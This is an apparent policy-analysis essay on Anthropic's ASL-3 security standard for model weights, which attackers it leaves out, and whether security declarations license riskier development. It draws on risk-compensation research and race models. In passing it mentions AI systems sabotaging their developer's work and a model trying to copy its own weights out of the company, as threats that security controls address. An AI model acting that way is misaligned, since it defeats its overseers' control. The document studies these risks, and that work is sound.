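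A criminal gang with such a model would still be in scope for ASL-3, since it doesn't have a state's resources. Anthropic's defences therefore have to keep improving to meet the same standard. Reapproving the safeguards every year helps if attackers' skills change slowly.

A state that steals weights has good reasons to keep them to itself. Sharing them could expose the theft and could arm terrorists who would attack the state. But the weights are then only as safe as the state's computers. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and within weeks the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread around the world. Greenblatt raised a related concern about Anthropic's argument, which is that thieves with no interest in weapons may want a model because it is valuable, and the weights could then spread widely.

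Suppose that, in the invented example, one in five thefts by states leads to criminals getting the weights. Each theft by a state then adds 21 units of expected harm instead of 1, and the yearly figure for states rises from 0.1 to 2.1, slightly more than the figure for criminals and terrorists who steal the weights themselves. The case for ignoring states therefore depends heavily on how often weights stolen by states leak to criminals, which nobody knows.

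A thief can also improve stolen weights. Anthropic left a margin for this in its tests, but only for "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those available to a moderately resourced group without much custom infrastructure or confidential information. A state with its own AI laboratories has more resources than such a group. In the same policy, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training are worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year. A thief who kept up with that rate would reach a fourfold increase in about 15 months. At Anthropic, a fourfold increase triggers a full new test, after which the company can move its own copy to stronger protection, but not the thief's.

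For Opus 4 in May 2025, it's fair to call the argument reasonable.

 

Even Greenblatt had some sympathy for it in the case of weapons. But the policy applied the same standard to every later model up to the next thresholds, and a security standard has to be adequate for how stolen weights might be used for years after the theft.

### Models that speed up AI research

The argument is much weaker for models that speed up AI research, because the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out are among those who would benefit most from them. A state with its own weapons experts gains little from a model that can teach biology, but a state whose AI companies have fallen behind could gain a lot from one that can help with AI research.

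Greenblatt made this objection in May 2025. He guessed that a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work, just over Anthropic's first research threshold, might make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. He thought this threshold should probably require ASL-4 security. Under the policy, Anthropic might not have needed ASL-4 until research was going something like five times as fast. He also doubted that even ASL-4 would stop a state that made a serious effort.

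Anthropic answered in its log of changes that the danger at the first research threshold generally doesn't depend on theft. The company was more worried about AI systems sabotaging its work. This explains why it also required a written case about the model's goals, but it makes the choice of ASL-3 security harder to understand. The baseline standard might have been enough if theft hardly matters at this threshold, and if theft does matter, the standard should cover the states most likely to attempt it.

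Two things partly explain this. First, some security controls also work against a misbehaving model. For example, a limit on outbound traffic applies to a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. Second, Anthropic treated ASL-3 as an "intermediate goal", which it aimed to have met or nearly met by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The schedule is sensible for a security team, but it doesn't show that ASL-3 is strong enough for the threat.

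The claim that jailbreaks are likelier than theft also assumes that outsiders can use the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than its top model, Mythos, and didn't plan to release it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The public can't jailbreak an unreleased model, but stealing the weights may be the most direct way for a foreign laboratory to get it.

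### What Anthropic recommends and what it plans

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic no longer argues that security against non-state thieves is enough at the higher thresholds. The policy's main table lists the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's SL4 for the thresholds on new kinds of chemical or biological weapons and on automated AI research, but plans less than that for itself.

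The gap concerns insiders as well as states. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, shouldn't gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. ASL-3 excludes threats from any employee who can even request access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic's expectations for itself also vary by row. For known kinds of weapons and for misaligned models, it expects to keep meeting the industry recommendations, though it can't guarantee this. It states no such expectation for new kinds of weapons. For automated research, it "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, which it could do without coming near SL4. SL4 appears only in the rows for new kinds of weapons and automated research, so Anthropic probably doesn't expect to reach it alone.

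Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. It also ties the recommended security level to the strongest plausible attackers who aren't under a credible safety regime, and says that those under such a regime needn't treat each other as threats. An international agreement could therefore narrow the gap between recommended and actual security without anyone building better defences.

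At the research threshold, Anthropic's goal is that stealing weights doesn't make any team, including one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Even SL4 might not achieve this, because stopping a top-priority operation by such a state requires SL5, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5. Anthropic's research projects explore unconventional ways to keep out the world's best-resourced attackers, which is worth doing but won't protect any weights until the projects succeed.

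Anthropic used to call partial protection adequate and now calls it what a single company can promise. The new description is more candid but also more worrying, because the company may go ahead with the models anyway.

### Where readers find the limits

How easily a reader learns about the excluded attackers depends on which document he opens.

| Anthropic document | Attackers covered | Attackers not covered | Where the exclusions appear |
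|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Seven groups, from hacktivists to untargeted state campaigns | States that target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups, sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Main text; insiders in a footnote |
| Announcement of ASL-3 (May 2025) | "Sophisticated non-state attackers" | No list in the main text | – |
| Report on ASL-3 (May 2025) | Much the same groups as the policy | Nation-state and "APT-level" attackers, sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Page 12; the policy's own wording in an appendix |
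| Risk Report (August 2026) | Cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, states with new zero-day attacks | Appendix 6.4 |

The policy is the best of these on scope. It lists the attackers it covers next to those it doesn't, and gives a reason for excluding the states and the ten groups. It is weaker on the remaining risk of theft, because readers have to infer from "most attackers" that some attackers in scope will succeed.

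The announcement probably had the most readers, and it is the easiest to misunderstand. Anthropic described ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", which sounds more like praise for the security than a limit on it. The phrase is also broader than the policy, which excludes the most sophisticated non-state groups. Anthropic did say it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders, so an attentive reader could guess that the protection had a gap.

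In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic stated the exclusions bluntly but left one vague. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, meaning skilled attackers who break in and stay hidden for a long time, but security firms use the label loosely. The policy's figure of about ten non-state groups is missing from the list on page 12 and appears only in an appendix, where Anthropic quotes the standard in full. The report is better than the policy on residual risk. Anthropic disclaimed "total assurance" and admitted that some exceptions to its controls were still unresolved, though it didn't estimate the chance of a theft.

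Anthropic was most open about the remaining risk in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to ai.rud.is, it acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks. It also expected the problem to get harder, because new data centres come online with uneven security and models improve faster than defences do. As Anthropic makes its models harder to copy through ordinary use, for example by distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers), stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

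In 2025, Anthropic left states out of the attackers it aimed to protect against because the model wouldn't help them much. That is a reason to accept the risk, whereas the admission that nobody can stop states only explains why the risk is hard to avoid. The admission deserves more prominence than an appendix to a 186-page report. The previous Risk Report, in February, also left weight security to an appendix, on page 100.

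Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, so a reader who knows to consult RAND's report can look up which attackers each level should stop. This makes the target clear, but the reader still can't tell whether the company has reached it. OpenAI's label "High" describes how dangerous the model is, and a reader can't tell from it which attackers the security controls should stop. The regular outside audits OpenAI promises would be more informative if the auditors named those attackers in a public conclusion.

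### A declaration that includes its limits

A developer could state the main limits in the declaration itself. The version below rewrites the Opus 4 declaration using what Anthropic published at the time, with blanks for facts it didn't publish.

The six-month expiry date is invented, but it matches the interval after which accumulated improvements triggered a full new test under version 2.2, and it is half as long as an approval of the safeguards could last. Even six months may be too long. The August 2026 Risk Report covered events only up to 15 July, and thezvi remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

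> As of 22 May 2025, Anthropic believes it can stop most attempts to steal the Claude Opus 4 weights by hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, untargeted state campaigns, and employees who neither have nor can request access to systems that process the weights. It does not claim to stop states that target it, about ten other groups with similar resources, employees who can get access to those systems, or anyone a state has compromised. Staff of its cloud providers [are/are not] covered. Anthropic expects that a theft by a state would add little to the danger from weapons, but it could not recall the weights or prevent the thief from improving or sharing them. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the controls and recommended improvements. Between [date] and [date], [number] independent teams tried to steal the weights, and [number] succeeded. The limits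 on outbound traffic are preliminary, and [number] exceptions to other controls remain open. This declaration expires on 22 November 2025, or earlier if Anthropic trains a model with four times the effective compute, no longer believes it can stop one of the attackers listed first, or finds a serious flaw that it can't fix at once.

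## When added protection leads to added risk

A driver whose car gets better brakes may start driving faster. This is called risk compensation, and a developer might similarly train a more dangerous model after improving its security. The net effect on safety depends on how much of the gain people use up by taking more risk, which researchers call the offset. Suppose new brakes would prevent 100 crashes a year if everyone kept driving as before. If they do prevent 100, there is no offset. If they prevent 60, the offset is partial, and if they prevent none, it is full. If crashes increase, the offset is more than full.

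### Peltzman and the car safety rules

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the safety features that the US government made carmakers fit in the mid to late 1960s, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1975. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

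Peltzman thought drivers had a "demand for risk" and would drive faster in a safer car because a crash was less likely to kill them. He concluded that additional deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars cancelled out the benefit to occupants. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed out that other researchers had found a large fall in occupant deaths. Peltzman had inferred the offset from trends in published death figures and economic conditions, so his conclusion depended heavily on his estimate of what the death rate would have been without the safety rules.

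Later economists using similar data mostly found a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits seemed to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Buckle up or slow down* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) estimated a substantial offset, though imprecisely.

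National totals are poor evidence on this because they mix drivers of safer cars with everyone else. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) therefore used data on individual drivers in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They found that careful drivers were more likely to get airbags and anti-lock brakes, but the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had used the extra safety to make quicker trips, which would fully offset the devices' benefit.

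Seat belt laws, by contrast, don't seem to have made drivers more reckless. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav tracked belt use and road deaths in every US jurisdiction from 1983 to 1997. States passed belt laws at different times, so they could compare places that had just passed one with places that hadn't. They also allowed for the possibility that people buckle up more where roads are deadlier. The laws were associated with a 4–6% fall in deaths among vehicle occupants. Cohen and Einav found no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which would be expected if belted drivers had become reckless. The benefit was smaller than the government had estimated, but that could simply mean the estimate was too high.

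*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) reproduced the result and added 22 years of data. The replication database FORRT records the updated estimate as a 5–9% fall in occupant deaths under primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. This is the best-supported result in the driving literature, and it suggests an offset close to zero.

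### Wilde's constant risk and the Munich taxis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. He argued that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour until the danger they perceive matches it. On this theory, known as risk homeostasis, a safety device can't reduce accidents for long unless it also changes how much risk people are willing to accept.

One of Wilde's examples was Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. According to *Risk homeostasis*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, the death rate fell markedly for 18 months and then returned to its earlier trend. Wilde thought drivers had taken more care while the new arrangement felt dangerous and relaxed as they got used to it. The episode shows that people respond to danger they can feel, but it is much weaker evidence that they return to a fixed level of risk.

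In a trial in Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested the theory more directly, as they report in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. A taxi company fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that a driver can still steer while braking hard. The other taxis had ordinary brakes but were otherwise the same. The prediction was that anti-lock brakes would not reduce accidents because drivers would become less careful. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, so the brakes' safety benefit was fully offset, or slightly more than offset.

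Anti-lock brakes may lead to crashes for reasons other than recklessness. In later US crash records, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to hit the car ahead on a wet road but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner surprises the driver behind, even if its own driver is as careful as before. Taxi drivers may also gain more than most people from driving fast.

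The US road safety agency, NHTSA, ran a small trial with ordinary drivers. It lent them six cars fitted with recording instruments for two months each, one month with anti-lock brakes and one month without. The type of brake made no significant difference to any measure of driving, so the trial found no offsetting increase in risky driving. But a month may be too short for drivers to learn to rely on new brakes, and six cars are too few to detect a small change.

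*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, another study of taxi drivers, reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead more closely but went no faster, possibly because traffic was too dense. It did not measure accidents. The results suggested that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that reduce the harm from them. If AI developers behave the same way, they would compensate more for weight security, which works by preventing thefts and does little to reduce the harm from one that succeeds.

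### Racing drivers and Italian seat belts

A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, so he has much more to gain than an ordinary driver from trading added safety for speed. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that drivers fully offset the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash less deadly, the opposite of the pattern among taxi drivers. A racing driver may be willing to crash more often if he expects to escape serious injury.

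People can also comply with the easiest rules and neglect the rest. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) studied Italy's introduction of penalty points on driving licences. Seat-belt offences fell by 68%, but other traffic offences fell little or not at all. Accidents fell by 10%, but Benedettini and Nicita still reported a strong compensating effect, with newly belted drivers speeding and driving drunk more than they otherwise would have. A security standard with a name and a deadline may similarly attract effort at the expense of other work. Karnofsky worried that the focus on weights was drawing attention from duller security work.

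| Evidence | Comparison | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Peltzman, 1975 | US road deaths with and without design rules | Full |
| Crandall and Graham | US trends over time | Partial |
| Winston and colleagues | Individual drivers with and without airbags and anti-lock brakes | Full |
| Cohen and Einav | US jurisdictions before and after belt laws | No significant offset |
| Munich taxis | One fleet with two kinds of brake | Full or slightly more |
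| NHTSA | The same drivers with and without anti-lock brakes | Nil, in driving behaviour |
| Formula One | Races from 1963 to 1973 | Full |

These results fit the claim that people offset more of a safety gain by taking risks when they have more to win. For example, a racing driver may win a championship by driving recklessly, while a commuter wearing a seat belt gains little from it. The results don't support Wilde's stronger claim that people always return to the same level of risk.

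### Why a company differs from a driver

Careless drivers may die in the crashes they cause. If a company's model helped a terrorist, the company would suffer through lawsuits and lost customers, but strangers would suffer most of the harm. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for taking more risk because others will bear the harm. Risk compensation is a separate problem, in which people take more risk because an action has actually become less dangerous.

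Moral hazard could even reduce risk compensation. If fear of theft never held a company back, making theft less likely gives it little reason to change its plans. Any restraint on such a company probably comes from customers, regulators or its own permission rule. The average offset among drivers is also a poor guide to AI development, because it reflects millions of small adjustments, such as driving slightly faster when they feel slightly safer, and an AI company makes a few large decisions. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, a single approval could allow months of further training.

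Drivers also learn from near misses, but a company may not notice a theft, and a year without a known theft is weak evidence of good security. The company could therefore rely on faulty protection for much longer than a driver could rely on faulty brakes.

A foreign intelligence service may try harder to steal a better model, whereas a road doesn't get icier when people drive faster. If a security improvement leads a company to build a better model, the company can therefore face more danger than before, even if it has judged its own defences correctly.

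Competition is the difference that researchers have modelled most. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* accepts that seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep some of their benefit. But a company that gives up speed for safety may lose to a rival, and the post argues that this pressure can eliminate the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough.

### A developer with no rivals

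Risk compensation can occur without a rival developer. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a single AI developer. Other people first do an amount of safety work, S, and the developer then chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys. The chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S), which falls as capability increases and rises with more safety work.

The developer gets nothing if there is a disaster. Otherwise, it gets C plus the value of life without AI, which is set to 1 in this example. It therefore chooses C to maximise (C + 1) × e^(−C/S). The maximum is at C = S − 1 when S is greater than 1. When S is smaller, the developer does not deploy at all.

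| Safety work | Capability deployed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4, with capability held at 1 | 1 | 22% |
| 4, with the developer free to choose | 3 | 53% |
| 2, but the developer believes it is 4 | 3 | 78% |

Doubling the safety work would cut the risk from 39% to 22% if the developer kept deploying the same system. Instead, it deploys a system three times as capable, and the risk rises to 53%. The developer still prefers this outcome because it values the extra capability more than avoiding the added risk. In the last row, the developer thinks safety has doubled when it hasn't, and the result is much worse. An unchecked security declaration could have the same effect if it was wrong and the company's executives believed it.

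These figures are extreme because the benefits of capability grow without limit in the model. If the benefits had a limit, the offset would shrink as the developer approached that limit. The post uses this to explain why pilots seem to compensate less than racing drivers. A reckless flight would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so airlines have little to gain from being less cautious.

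One reader of the post objected that AI companies weren't showing "meaningful restraint". On this view, a company already going as fast as it can won't become less cautious, so extra safety work only helps. The objection is weaker now that Anthropic has postponed a training run, but it still applies to any developer that would ignore its own safety concerns. Such a developer may need protection more than a careful one does.

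### Developers in a race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states. Each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning the race but is also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

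In one example, the rivalry is fairly mild and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back by waiting, then deploying the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader doesn't. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

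If engineers reduce the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% and the example's other settings stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because both states abandon their caution. Further safety research then lowers the overall risk, since neither state is still holding back. Stafford and colleagues conclude that it may be better to share some safety insights only once they are good enough to reduce the risk substantially.

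Their model concerns states, but companies operate under laws and contracts that states can often ignore. Trager and Dafoe also worked on the model behind Modeling Cooperation's web app, which treats competitors more generally. In that model, safety improvements can also increase the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Safety improvements can be partly or fully offset under less unusual conditions. The web app also includes a performance boundary, beyond which extra capability is too expensive to pursue. Developers at that boundary can't easily offset a safety improvement by pursuing more capability, so the improvement reduces the risk.

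The closeness of the race also matters. A competitor with no real chance of winning may give up, but one that could still win by cutting corners may be more reckless than if it were level with its rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. They also cite earlier work in which a competitor that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability. AI companies could easily make that mistake because they keep much of their progress secret.

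Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 people into a simplified race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

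If people mainly compensate for risk, the group with a 60% maximum should have played less safely than the group with a 90% maximum. The researchers preregistered this prediction, but the two groups made unsafe choices about equally often. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

The players responded to each other instead. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In the study's fullest models, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds in the baseline case. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the findings need another test. The participants also risked only their own winnings, while a developer puts other people at risk. But if companies behave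 similarly, a rival's release may increase a developer's recklessness more than the developer's own security standard does.

### When a rule replaces effort

A developer can also offset a safety gain by doing less safety work, which economists call crowding out. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with two companies: a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both spend money on safety, and they share revenue that grows with the safety of the finished product.

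In a simple version with equal shares and equal costs, the developer might provide 0.5 units of safety and the specialist another 0.5, for a total of 1. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.9 anyway. The product ends up at 0.9, less safe than without the rule. The developer makes more money, while the specialist's profit almost disappears.

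A strong enough rule avoids this, and Laufer and colleagues find that suitable requirements on both companies can improve safety and leave both better off. The same problem could arise when a developer's model weights are held in a cloud provider's data centre. If a standard bound only the provider, the developer could spend less on its own security, and extending the standard to the developer would limit those savings.

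Crowding out can also happen within one company. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common assumption that developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If that limit is fixed, giving up more usefulness for weight security leaves less to give up for misuse filters or testing. Redwood cautions that developers don't always decide this way. A permission rule could raise the limit by giving the company a commercial reason to invest in security.

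### Moral licensing and open permission

People sometimes behave worse after doing something good, as though they had earned it. Psychologists call this moral licensing. In a typical experiment, some participants recall or do a good deed, and researchers check whether they then give less to charity than a control group. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

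The real effect may be smaller still, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. When Kuper and Bott corrected for this in 2019, the estimate shrank considerably, and one of their two methods left no effect. Blanken and colleagues had also tried and failed three times to reproduce a well-known experiment.

Moral licensing would require Anthropic's executives to feel that their security work had earned them some leeway, but a permission rule can lead to a riskier step without that feeling.

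The two explanations predict different behaviour. If a permission rule is responsible, the change should appear in the training runs and releases that the rule had blocked. Moral licensing could also make a company careless about things the standard never covered, such as the treatment of users' data. Because the laboratory evidence for moral licensing is so weak and the written rule is so clear, moral licensing adds little to the explanation of what a developer does after a declaration.

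### A later theft of a better model

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take the worry about added protection much further in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall from a greater height. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually and gets more powerful in the meantime, a measure that delays the first failure makes that failure worse.

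For model weights, the argument would be that better security replaces an early theft of a weak model with a later theft of a strong one. Cappelen and colleagues consider the replies that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, that people might find ways to limit the damage, and that they might learn from a failure. They doubt that any of these works easily, partly because safety measures depend on fallible people and near-perfect safety is hard to achieve.

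The comparison with climbing fails after the first fall, because an injured climber stops, but a developer that loses one model can train a stronger one, which thieves can steal too. An early theft prevents a worse one only if it frightens the company or its regulators into acting. Good security can also give people time to develop defences against what a stolen model could do. The argument is useful mainly as a reminder to count the harm from later models, which a yearly theft rate leaves out.

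### Expected harm and the break-even point

Expected harm from theft is the probability of theft multiplied by the harm a theft would cause. An invented case shows when a standard that leads to a more capable model still reduces it. Let 1 unit be the harm from a theft of the developer's current model. In a given year, non-state thieves have a 12% chance of stealing it and states have an 8% chance. Adding the two gives an expected harm of 0.20. (This counts a year with both thefts twice, which makes little difference here.)

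The developer then meets a standard that cuts the non-state risk to 2% but doesn't reduce the risk from states. If the developer keeps the same model, expected harm falls to 0.10. But the standard also allows the developer to train a more capable model. Theft of that model would do twice as much harm, and because states want it more, their chance of stealing it rises to 14%.

| | Non-state risk | State risk | Harm if stolen | Expected harm |
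|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, no standard | 12% | 8% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Current model, with standard | 2% | 8% | 1 | 0.10 |
| More capable model, with standard | 2% | 14% | 2 | 0.32 |
| More capable model, no standard | 12% | 14% | 2 | 0.52 |

If the developer would not have trained the new model without the standard, expected harm rises from 0.20 to 0.32. The added risk more than offsets the added protection, even though the standard worked as intended against the thieves it covers. If the developer would have trained the model anyway, the standard reduces expected harm from 0.52 to 0.32.

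Let q be the probability that the developer would have trained the new model unprotected. Without the standard, expected harm is 0.52 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q), or 0.20 + 0.32q. With the standard, the developer is certain to train the model, and expected harm is 0.32. The standard reduces expected harm only if 0.20 + 0.32q exceeds 0.32, so q must exceed 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or 37.5%.

The break-even point depends heavily on the attackers the standard doesn't cover. If the state risk had stayed at 8%, the new model's expected harm would be (2% + 8%) × 2, or 0.20, the same as before the standard, so the standard would help at any q above zero. The entire increase to 0.32 comes from states trying harder, so a developer can't tell whether its standard is good enough by looking only at the criminals it is meant to stop.

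A declaration may also make the developer more likely to train the new model without making it certain. Suppose the developer would never have trained the model unprotected, but has a 30% chance of training it under the standard. Expected harm with the standard is then 0.30 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.10, or about 0.17, which is lower than the original 0.20. In this case, the standard increases expected harm only if the chance of training exceeds about 45%.

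The calculation leaves out the benefits of the new model and harms unrelated to theft, such as misuse by paying customers. It also assumes that the alternative is either no new model or an unprotected one. A developer might instead wait for better security. Suppose it keeps its current model, without the standard, for the first half of the year, then trains the new one with protections that reduce the non-state risk to 2% and the state risk to 7%. The yearly rate of expected harm is 0.20 in the first half and 0.18 in the second, so the total for the year is 0.19, compared with 0.32 from going ahead at once.

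## What developers did before and after declaring standards met

No developer publishes the chance that it would have taken a riskier step without its security standard, so the best substitute is what companies did before and after declaring their standards met. In 2026, OpenAI stopped work for a few weeks until it had met new security requirements. Anthropic replaced the rule that required a security standard when meeting that standard might have taken years.

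### Signs of a licensing effect

If declaring a security standard met leads a company to do risky work it would otherwise have held back, outsiders should be able to see signs of it. The table lists four such signs, with an innocent explanation for each.

| What the record might show | Why it could be a licensing effect | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops, then restarts when the company declares a standard met | The declaration released the work | The company would have restarted then anyway |
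| A declaration comes within days of a launch | The company hurried the declaration so that it could launch | The launch waited for the security work |
| A company rewrites a standard or threshold just before it would apply | The company wanted permission more than protection | The old wording was faulty |
| A company holds back while it can't declare a standard met | The declaration really does control the work | The company would have been cautious without a rule |

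Restraint is the most informative of these, because a declaration can only allow work that the company would otherwise have held back. If a company never holds work back for lack of a declaration, its declarations probably don't allow much that wouldn't have happened anyway.

Timing is much weaker evidence, but it helps to know whether the launch date or the standard changed. Anthropic declared its ASL-3 standard met on the day it released Claude Opus 4, eight days after changing the standard to exclude more insiders. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a public version soon in the same announcement. OpenAI released the model two days later, but Fortune (2026) reports that a pause had already delayed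 the launch by a few weeks.

### What the old policy changed at Anthropic

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these frameworks in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped that if a company had said it was unsafe to train a model without certain protections, it would work hard to put them in place, if only to avoid embarrassment.

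By Karnofsky's account, this worked best against misuse. He believes that without the policy, Anthropic's models would have been easier to jailbreak for the few uses that worried the company most. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because of the policy. Deploying the filters was harder because it required many teams that had other work. Engineers had to build them into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners to run the same filters. The teams cooperated because everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal. He isn't sure the goal deserved so much effort.

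The declaration also made some protections harder to relax. Karnofsky worked on the report that explained why Anthropic believed it met ASL-3. Later, when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update to the report. This is the opposite of a licensing effect, because a company that has described its protections in public has a reason not to weaken them. However, having to explain changes only helps when people notice them. For eleven months after the declaration, Anthropic's filters didn't run on outside contractors' conversations, and nobody at the company noticed.

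None of this shows that Anthropic would have held Opus 4 back if it hadn't been able to declare the standard met. Karnofsky doesn't think the old policy ever made people sacrifice all their other objectives for safety goals. He also doesn't believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he's right about Anthropic in May 2025, the company would probably have rewritten the policy rather than shelve the model. In that case, the declaration did little to make the release possible, and its main effect was the added protection. But Karnofsky was defending the decision to drop the rule, which is easier to defend if the rule could never have stopped much.

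### Pressure to stay below the next threshold

The old policy gave few details about the next standard, ASL-4, but people generally took it to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the standard by then. Anthropic could pause development, perhaps for years, or prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

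The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try approaches that would probably fail and waste their time, or improve security gradually and hope the company wouldn't have to meet the standard soon.

If Anthropic declared a model over one of these thresholds, its own policy would force it to pause or slow down alone, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the protections were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

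When a company cannot achieve strong security, all the pressure to allow riskier work is on the judgement about the model. The company could then get permission for that work without declaring any security standard met.

According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic determined on 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. The policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, and subjective assessments are a weak way to meet it.

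Anthropic partly made up for this. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports serve a similar purpose to the written case about a model's goals that the policy required above the threshold, so the company did something close to the required work without declaring the threshold crossed. This supports Karnofsky's view that Anthropic's calls were reasonable, but only where crossing a threshold would have required little extra work. Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security that this threshold required. His view is harder to check for the thresholds that would have required ASL-4, where honestly declaring a threshold crossed could have meant a long pause.

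### How Karnofsky's critics replied

One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* saw the admission of pressure as a serious reason to doubt that Anthropic can govern itself. On this view, the company found that an honest answer would have serious consequences for it, and responded by removing those consequences. Safety and commercial success will conflict more as models improve, and Anthropic will now face that conflict without a commitment to pause.

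Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, like most people's reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He didn't think this pressure showed a problem with how the company was run. He also argued that a looser commitment isn't always more reckless, since pausing might not be the best way to reduce risk.

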